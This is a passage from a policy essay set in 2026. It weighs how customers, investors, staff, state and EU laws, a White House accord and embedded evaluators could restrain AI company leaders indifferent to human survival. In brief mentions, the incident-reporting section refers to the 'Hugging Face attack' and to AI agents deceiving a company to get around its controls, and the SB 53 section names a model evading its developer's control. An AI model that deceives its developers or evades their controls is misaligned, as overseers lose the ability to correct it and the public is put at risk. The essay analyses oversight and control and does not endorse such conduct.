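A serious accident at one developer could also hurt the others. Anthropic told investors that an incident involving anyone's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring "sweeping regulatory responses", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This gives careful companies a reason to want their rivals to be careful too, but it also weakens the reward for being careful, since a good safety record would not fully protect a company from the effects of another's accident.

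Unhappy shareholders in SpaceX and Anthropic can sell their shares, but they can't replace the leader. Musk controls 85.1% of SpaceX's votes, according to Teslarati's *SpaceX’s Gwynne Shotwell just made a quiet gesture toward Tesla* (2026). Anthropic's founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. After the share sale, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe and not to "bend to either business or political pressure". The founders' voting power makes that promise easier to keep, but the same kind of power would let an indifferent leader ignore shareholders who wanted more safety work.

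### What Musk's post cost him

Musk's October post about the biological bootloader alarmed many commentators, but there is little sign that it hurt his companies. SpaceX's shares closed at $146.03 on 16 October, 11 days after the post, above their initial offering price of $135 in June and their low of about $105 in August. The price is weak evidence either way, because SpaceX had recently announced a successful Starship flight and a large computing contract.

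Customers do not seem to have left either. Daily users of Grok Bot, an AI agent that carries out tasks for paying subscribers, rose from under 100,000 in early September to more than 600,000 by late October, according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026). When SpaceX restricted their use of it around 1 November, Musk said the service cost too much to run compared with what it earned. The post may have slowed growth, but it did not reverse it.

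This is what we would expect if customers judge the product and not its owner's philosophy. The post gave them no information about whether Grok Bot would book the right flight. Some businesses may have quietly chosen another supplier, and a company deciding whether to depend on xAI for ten years might care more about the owner's philosophy than a subscriber who can cancel next month.

### Learning what not to say

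The criticism could still affect what leaders say. A leader who accepts the replacement of humanity, and sees how people reacted to Musk, can avoid the same reaction by keeping quiet, without spending the billions that more alignment research might cost. People are far more likely to criticize a leader for stating this view than for underinvesting in alignment, because anyone can read a post but outsiders can't see a safety budget.

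Selling shares gives leaders another reason to be quiet. When Musk testified against OpenAI in April 2026, he argued that a company seeking profit could not make AI safely, then acknowledged that xAI sought profit. Axios reported that he could avoid elaborating because SpaceX was in a quiet period, when securities rules limit what a company can say before a share offering.

Leaders who care about human survival may also have something to hide from investors. thezvi thinks that in its filing, Anthropic plays down the danger of AI and its own willingness to accept real costs for safety, because the company wants to look as much like a normal business as possible. If so, leaders have a reason to sound like moderates who expect safety and profit to go together, whether or not they care about survival.

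Criticizing leaders who admit they are indifferent to human survival could destroy much of the evidence about who is indifferent. Suppose that one leader in five is indifferent, and that half of those would say so publicly if they faced no criticism. A leader who had never said so would then have about an 11% chance of being indifferent, so silence would be mildly reassuring. If criticism left the number of indifferent leaders unchanged but meant that only one in 20 of them would speak up, the chance for a silent leader would be about 19%, almost the same as the 20% we assumed before hearing anything.

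Pretending to care about human survival can have some real effects. A leader who keeps promising to put safety first may have to employ people who believe the promise, and they may object when the company breaks it. But leaders' kind remarks about humanity are now weaker evidence of what they believe than what they said before October 2026 or wrote in private messages that a court later made public.

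## What staff can and cannot force

Employees see things that customers and investors can't, such as a manager refusing a request for chips or ignoring a warning before a launch. Many also have skills that rivals would pay very well for. If they care about human survival and their leader doesn't, they may be able to make the company more careful than the leader wants.

### What each kind of pressure needs

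In the earlier launch example, a delay that costs $2bn is worth only $1bn to the indifferent leader, who therefore refuses it. Suppose each researcher who resigned would cost the company $20m in lost work and recruitment. If 50 would resign over the launch, going ahead would cost another $1bn, and the leader would see launching and delaying as equally good. If the leader expected only one in ten to carry out the threat, 500 researchers would have to threaten to resign to have the same effect. The figures are invented, but they show how staff could delay a launch even if the leader remained indifferent to human survival.

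A threat to quit only works if the company believes it. Quitting is hard for AI researchers because they are paid partly in shares that take years to earn, and some foreign researchers hold visas tied to their employer. Those who do leave can usually move most easily to a rival, which may be no safer and will move faster with their help.

Staff also need to know that others would join them, since nobody wants to resign alone and watch the launch go ahead. A public letter can help. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes one about military uses of AI, whose signatories accused the US government of making each company afraid that the other would give in. They wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

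Staff letters are most useful when they ask for something the company can grant. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. But the contract was tiny compared with Google's revenue, so giving it up was much easier than delaying a major AI model would be.

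Objecting internally requires less sacrifice than resigning and can prevent a mistake before anyone outside hears of it. But it mostly works by giving the leader information. A leader who cares about human survival may change course on learning that a system is more dangerous than it seemed, but an indifferent leader has less reason to, unless the danger also threatens the company or the objectors might do something more drastic. Objecting can also be risky, if Devin Kim is right that xAI fired him for it.

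Whistleblowers need evidence, someone outside the company who can act on it, and some protection from retaliation, which depends largely on the law. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published a letter about obstacles to whistleblowing. According to The Hill, they wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues".

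They had good reason to worry. Until the previous month, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this requirement within days of the press revealing it. So press exposure can end a practice quickly, at least when it is embarrassing and easy to abandon.

### The revolt that brought Altman back

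The most successful staff revolt at an AI company backed its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

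The employees had nearly everything they needed to make their threat work. Microsoft had offered them jobs, they knew that almost all their colleagues had signed, and the board could meet their demand immediately. They also had a lot of money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

It would be wrong to call the employees' letter a vote against safety. The board gave employees very little explanation for removing Altman, and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the reason was not any specific disagreement about safety. Many employees may simply have wanted to save the company. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, signed the letter.

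Still, the revolt weakened the people best placed to restrain OpenAI's leader. Most of Kahn's sources said Sutskever's team found it harder to get computing power afterwards. A popular leader who accepted the replacement of humanity could benefit from the same loyalty. If a board tried to remove that leader for taking too much risk, employees with valuable shares might force it to back down, even if few of them shared the leader's philosophy.

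### A letter the chief executives could support

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day and counted 1,134, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324, with Sutskever among them.

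The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. They did not ask their own employers to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

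This modesty probably explains why so many people signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi praises the letter for separating preparations for a slowdown from the slowdown itself, for talking about "pacing" instead of a pause, and for not spelling out the danger of extinction. People could still sign if they thought the danger was uncertain or that it was too early to act. Some signatories wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival required coordination to slow the race.

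OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the idea of a slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' letter, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026).

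The letter is poor evidence that staff can constrain a leader. One chief executive signed it and another's company helped to write it, so neither gave up anything he wanted to keep. Its claim that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone may even have made their position more comfortable. An indifferent leader could endorse that claim and change nothing while waiting for an international agreement that might never come.

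The letter could matter more later. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, said that it helps establish "common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. If a company refused to join a workable agreement, its researchers would already know that hundreds of colleagues supported the idea, which would make it easier to organise a threat to leave. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing such arrangements themselves before the government got involved.

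Judging by the list of signatories, this pressure is likely to be weak at xAI. On the first day, Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. All other companies together, including xAI, had at most 18. Worried staff would matter most at xAI, because Elon Musk seems more relaxed about losing control of AI than the other leaders do. The low count doesn't prove that xAI's employees agree with him, since some may not have heard about the letter in time and others may have been afraid to sign.

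Staff outside xAI were afraid too. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories, 267 people, kept their names off the public list, even though the request was mild and some of the most senior people in the industry had signed openly. More of them would presumably be afraid if a letter demanded something a leader opposed.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July and resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, on 8 September. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly, and that both were "gambling with our lives".

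Coxon did not accuse his colleagues of indifference. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it was under. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek report of his Wall Street Journal interview, says he had joined Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere. He left because he no longer believed any company could responsibly develop AI beyond human abilities without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

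He describes his two employers differently in his posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish translation. There he says that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway because they expected nobody else to act responsibly. Either attitude allows the work to continue without anyone having to accept human extinction.

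Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AIs whose work they can't easily check. According to TechCentral.ie, Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true at Anthropic, ordinary employees and their bosses share a fear and have mostly decided to carry on. We can therefore learn little from Coxon's case about what would happen if staff had to overcome a leader who didn't share the fear.

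His resignation post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some employees at the companies urged executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards, according to a New York Times report that the Irish Times republished as *Gambling with our lives* (2026). One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

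The leaders soon responded, at least in words. Altman told employees at a meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with it, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the effort.

The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but he was probably not the main cause. Altman had already said in July that developers might have to pace AI development, and Amodei had signed the letter. The Hugging Face attack had frightened people across the industry well before September. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned, but companies usually take longer than a day to find and appoint a director.

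It is also hard to find a costly decision that resulted from the resignation, and no company is known to have stopped training a model because of it. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 less than three weeks later and sold its shares to the public in November. Altman's offer to slow down depended on his rivals, and the New York Times reported that companies feared an agreement among themselves to do so could break competition law. Employees can threaten their own employer, but they can't authorize it to make a deal with its rivals, and they can't stop a Chinese developer from catching up.

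Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon acknowledged his departure would not slow the race. Leaving can also weaken the objectors who stay. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would oppose a dangerous launch, and 20 of them resign in protest. Opponents then fall from 30% of the researchers to 12.5%, and the leader faces less opposition to the next launch. Unless the resignations are expensive or embarrassing enough to change the company's behaviour, they leave the company with staff who object less.

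Some researchers are trying to use their influence without leaving. In the week Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She urged those who stayed to ask how to use their leverage. Christiano made a related choice when he joined OpenAI's board, although he expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without better alignment. He may have more influence there than as a critic, but his membership also lends the company some of his reputation.

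### How many staff accept extinction?

Staff can counteract an indifferent leader only if enough of them disagree. The most specific estimates come from Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, whom Hendrycks quotes in his essay for AI Frontiers. Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think humanity should embrace extinction because AI will be fitter for survival, and that about 10% think AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better off if it replaces us entirely.

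These figures come from one man's experience. In 2024, Critch said he had talked to hundreds of colleagues in the field, and that many had told him humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and should give way to AI. He estimated that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, felt all right about causing human extinction. His separate estimates for the two views add up to 15% if nobody holds both, which is above the top of that range.

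His conversations could lead him to overestimate or underestimate how common this view is. People who hold it may seek out someone known for discussing it, and an educated person who calmly welcomes the end of humanity is hard to forget. But some people would hide the view even from a friend. "AI professionals" is also a much broader group than the researchers at a few leading companies, and the leaders of those companies are a smaller group still.

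Ruxandra Teslo gives a similar but vaguer account in an essay she wrote after three weeks in San Francisco. She had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. But she didn't think this view was common, and wrote that most people she met wanted humanity to survive.

Many of those people were willing to let a benevolent AI run the world. They would presumably object to a leader who was happy for everyone to die, but they might not object to one who planned to give up human control early, even though that could also kill everyone if the AI turned out to be less benevolent than it seemed. Staff are therefore a better safeguard against open contempt for humanity than against a premature handover.

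Nobody seems to have published a proper survey of how many AI researchers would accept human extinction. In the best-known surveys, researchers estimate how likely it is. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports on one of these, which the research group AI Impacts conducted among thousands of researchers. One question gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so a respondent who would have welcomed it had no obvious way to say so.

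In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This doesn't show whether the other 97% mind if humanity dies out. A researcher might think extinction is impossible, or give it a 5% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes critics who consider discrimination, privacy and labour rights more pressing, and those critics may value human survival as much as anyone. Someone who hoped that AI would replace humanity would also be among the 97%.

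The survey suggests that extinction would not be most AI researchers' main reason for confronting an employer. But it covered the whole field, and people at the leading companies seem considerably more worried.

A survey could protect respondents while asking them directly whether they would accept the deaths of everyone alive. Each respondent would secretly toss a coin, answer yes if it came up heads, and answer truthfully if it came up tails. If 10% of researchers would accept those deaths, about 55% would answer yes, and nobody could tell from a yes what that person believed. With 4,000 respondents, the estimate would be accurate to within about three percentage points. With 300 respondents from one company, the margin of error would be about 11 points, too large to compare the company's staff with its leader.

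Even if Critch's higher total is right, 85% of AI professionals do not accept extinction for either of his reasons. A leader who did would be in the minority at a company whose staff held typical views. But companies don't hire at random. People who find the leader's views repellent might never apply, and the leader can promote those who agree.

Companies can also get rid of people who hold the view. Michael Druggan expressed successionist opinions on X in 2025, shortly before he left xAI, and said he had lost his job over his posts about AI philosophy. This is only his account of why he lost his job, and it doesn't show whether Musk objected to the opinion or to the publicity.

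If Musk objected to the opinion, the case is an example of a leader acting against successionism even though it meant losing a skilled employee. If he objected to the publicity, the company only taught other successionists to keep quiet. Hendrycks thinks they may keep quiet at work too, which would limit their influence. In either case, xAI could remove Druggan for his philosophy, but its employees had no comparable way to remove Musk when he alarmed people with his own post about a year later.

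### When AI does the researchers' work

Employees have influence mainly because companies need them, and AI may reduce that need. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led, so the figure is only a rough guide. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code.

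In the example of the threatened launch, each departure cost the company $20m, so 50 departures were enough to change the decision. If agents could take over most of a departing researcher's work, the cost might fall to $5m. It would then take 200 departures to have the same effect, and the company might no longer employ that many researchers.

Automation could also make a few people more powerful. Someone who directs thousands of agents, or has judgment the agents lack, might be harder to replace than any researcher is today. If losing such a person would cost $100m, ten of them could stop the launch. But a leader would find it easier to choose ten loyal people and pay them enough to stay than to win over hundreds.

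Hendrycks welcomes staff's loss of leverage. He argues in AI Frontiers that as AI development depends less on individual talent, the government will have a chance to remove utilitarians' influence at AI companies. But this change would also let a leader who is indifferent to human survival do without researchers who care about it. The change protects humanity only if whoever gains the power cares more about humanity than the researchers did.

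Whistleblowing would become harder too. Today, hundreds of people may know that a company cut short a safety test, and any of them could tell a journalist or a regulator. If AI agents ran the test and only three people read the results, the company's leader would need only those three to stay quiet, and anyone investigating a leak would have only three suspects.

Staff might lose their leverage just as the danger grows. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" were most worried about AI systems that improve AI faster than people can follow, and a company with such systems would need few of the people who signed. Researchers therefore have a reason to demand commitments now, while their departure would still harm the company. A promise from the leader would not be enough, because the leader could break it once the researchers were no longer needed.

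## What laws and outside auditors require

Legal pressure is likely to depend less on a leader's values than any other counterpressure does, because a company that fails to report an accident owes the same fine whether its leader values human survival or would welcome extinction. Legal penalties also don't rely on customers noticing faults or on staff risking their jobs to refuse dangerous work.

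To change what an indifferent leader does, a law has to penalize conduct that comes before human extinction, such as launching a model without assessing its dangers, because nobody would be left to collect a fine afterward. The law's effect on alignment depends on which conduct it covers and how large the penalties are.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires these large developers to publish and follow a safety plan called a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does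 about the danger, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. One of the listed causes is a model that evades its developer's control, so a company's plan has to deal with loss of control. SB 53 doesn't require any particular alignment work, so the company could promise years of research on controlling superintelligence or just a few tests before each launch. The company is liable if it breaks those promises.

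A company can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days of the change. A developer whose plan included a pledge to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped, could legally withdraw the pledge and explain why up to 30 days later.

Most of the other duties require developers to disclose information. When a large developer launches a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Customers never see internal models, so this duty covers a risk that market pressure doesn't address.

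SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but it defines such incidents narrowly. As far as anyone knows, the Hugging Face attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI would therefore have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

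The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in force from 1 January 2027, imposes nearly the same duties. It requires a plan that describes the company's methods "in detail" and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. Some duties begin in January 2027, but large developers don't need a safety plan or an annual audit until January 2028.

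The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets sensible rules for auditors. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor can read unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real power. Outsiders rarely learn this about an AI company, so the audits could help them a lot in judging its leaders.

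The auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law, not whether its models are safe. A company with a weak plan could pass the audit by following that plan. The public will see only a redacted version of the auditor's report.

### What the European Union requires

Developers that sell general-purpose AI models in the EU have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, which is a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

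Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The duty to reduce risk is stronger than anything in the state laws, because a company could breach it even while following its own plan. The Act's preamble also lists problems with aligning a model to human intent among the possible sources of systemic risk. Of the four laws, the Act comes closest to requiring alignment work, although a company might argue that monitoring and filters reduce the risk enough.

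A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to treat loss of control as one of four main risks, and to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They also agree to give the people responsible for safety appropriate money, staff and computing power. But the code doesn't specify amounts, and each company defines acceptable risk for itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

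| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Must do alignment work | No | No | No | Must reduce systemic risk, by methods the company chooses |
| Must have a safety plan and follow it | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Under the code |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
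| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Minimum spending | None | None | None | None |
| Largest fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m per violation | $1m, then $3m per violation | 3% of turnover or €15m |

### Whether an official can stop a launch

None of these laws sets the minimum level of spending that closed much of the gap between the two leaders in the earlier model. Companies will spend money to comply, but a good deal of it will go to lawyers, documents and auditors.

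The state laws also give officials no power to stop a dangerous launch. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and no evidence about safety. A company that refuses to file owes $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the cost of running the scheme.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Scott Wiener, the state senator who later wrote SB 53. According to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, earlier proposals would have required a "kill switch" for some AI systems and third-party audits. The California Legislature's analysis describes SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach".

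The European Commission has more power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply among the grounds for a fine. But the Commission can only remove the model from the European market, so it can't stop an American company from training the model, using it internally or selling it at home. A court could perhaps go further, and Florida's attorney general has asked one to do so with OpenAI's training.

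### A fine compared with a delay

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with $40bn in revenue, 3% is $1.2bn. (The €15 million figure only matters to companies with turnover below €500 million.)

Suppose this company has a new model that would bring in an extra $8bn a year. Each week of delay would then cost it about $150m, so we can express each maximum fine as a length of delay.

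| Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Delay that costs the same |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1m | 0.0025% | About an hour |
| New York or Illinois, $3m for a repeat violation | 0.0075% | About three hours |
| European Union, $1.2bn | 3% | About eight weeks |

A leader who cares only about money would pay a $1m fine to avoid even a one-day delay. The state fines alone therefore can't deter violations when complying is expensive, although a company might still want to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

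The European fine is large enough to affect a launch decision. In the earlier example, a delay cost $2bn and was worth only $1bn to the indifferent leader, who was therefore $1bn better off launching. The maximum fine of $1.2bn would reverse that decision if it were certain, or if the leader thought its chance was at least 83%. A chance that high seems unlikely, since the Commission would have to find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and then choose the maximum.

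However, the law could be decisive even when the fine alone is too small, because other pressures can add to it. If the leader also expected 25 researchers to resign, at a cost of $20m each, a 42% chance of the maximum fine would be enough.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Regulators can only punish violations they know about. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. If an employee shows that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

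Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints and share those complaints with their officers and directors every quarter. If a complaint accuses an officer, the company doesn't have to show it to that officer. This makes it harder for an indifferent chief executive to keep bad news from the board.

But SB 53 gives these protections only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but it helps less when the dangerous decision is legal. Illinois protects the same group as California and requires a similar internal channel, but its AI law doesn't include the same rules on proof and legal fees. New York's law has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend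 on general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers reports of AI Act breaches.

Legal protection also depends on whom an employee tells. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes Balesni's account. Even if the two men are right, SB 53 might not help them, because it protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and colleagues with the power to act, but not reports to outside evaluators or journalists.

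### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
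3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports.

The accord is in one respect more relevant to alignment than the state laws, because it mentions monitoring alignment during training. But it has no penalties and no supervising agency. Trump called it "morally binding", but a moral obligation is probably least persuasive to the leaders critics worry about most.

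After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

### Embedded evaluators

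Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the other signatories. On 12 September, Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the same access as its employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

There is a good reason to want this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model, shortly before its release, could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. They also can't see whether a company's monitors cover all of its models or how its staff respond to warnings. (Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument seems right.)

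Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish the results. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture is the least convincing choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Illinois's ban on financial interests might stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic there, but a court could decide that the ban covers only ownership.

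OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He adds that nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them and that the pilot may lead to something better.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Even if an evaluator with excellent access tells a leader that a model is dangerous, the leader still decides whether to launch it.

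### Why promises bind an indifferent leader least

In the launch example, the caring leader would delay even without a promise. The indifferent leader gains $1bn by launching, so will keep a promise to delay only if breaking it would cost more than $1bn in lost customers, departing staff or new regulation.

A developer usually suffers less for withdrawing a promise in advance than for breaking it in a crisis. An indifferent leader could admit evaluators while their reports were favourable, then end the arrangement, citing confidentiality, before they examined a more dangerous model. Leaders who care about human survival also withdraw promises when rivals get close, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

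Still, voluntary measures can become harder to abandon. SB 53 requires a company to follow any measure it writes into its official safety plan until it changes the plan. Published evaluations would also give regulators and customers evidence they now lack, and people would notice if a company expelled its evaluators. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord itself binding.

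### How a leader could respond to the law

Moving elsewhere would do little to free a developer from these laws. The EU's rules apply to any developer that sells a model there, wherever it has its headquarters, and New York's apply to models that operate even partly in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, since developers want customers everywhere. But a company can give up a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its models from Europe. A developer whose main plan was to use AI to build better AI could launch there later and lose little.

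A developer can also stay below the thresholds. The 20-watt agent that Richard Sutton's Oak Lab hopes to build would probably need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If the lab succeeds, the American laws might not apply to a highly capable AI that never stops learning.

The state laws penalize developers for breaking their own safety plans, which gives a leader who cares only about penalties a reason to promise as little as possible. If one company promises to stop training any model that resists correction, and another promises to consider appropriate measures, only the first runs much risk of a fine, because the second's promise is too vague to break easily. The laws would still have some effect on a careless company. xAI faced no legal penalty when it missed its own deadline for a safety plan in 2025, but a large developer with no plan now breaks the law in California.

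Developers' most effective response to a law is to change it before it applies. After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed changes to scale it back (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version cut the maximum fines by 90%. The original maximums were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

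The original bill prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which may be a more important change than the smaller fines that got attention. Even a $30 million fine would have cost the company with $40bn in revenue only as much as about a day and a half of delay. An indifferent leader would have had much more reason to fear the ban, especially if a court could have enforced it before a launch.

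Companies with worried leaders lobby too, so lobbying alone is not evidence of indifference. Illinois legislators changed SB 315 partly to address Anthropic's concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The changes clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. We could learn something about a leader from lobbying only if we knew whether the company was trying to make a rule workable or remove it.

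A leader with influence in Washington might be able to weaken all three state laws at once. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the White House has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and has threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that pass them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 explicitly defers to federal law where the two conflict.
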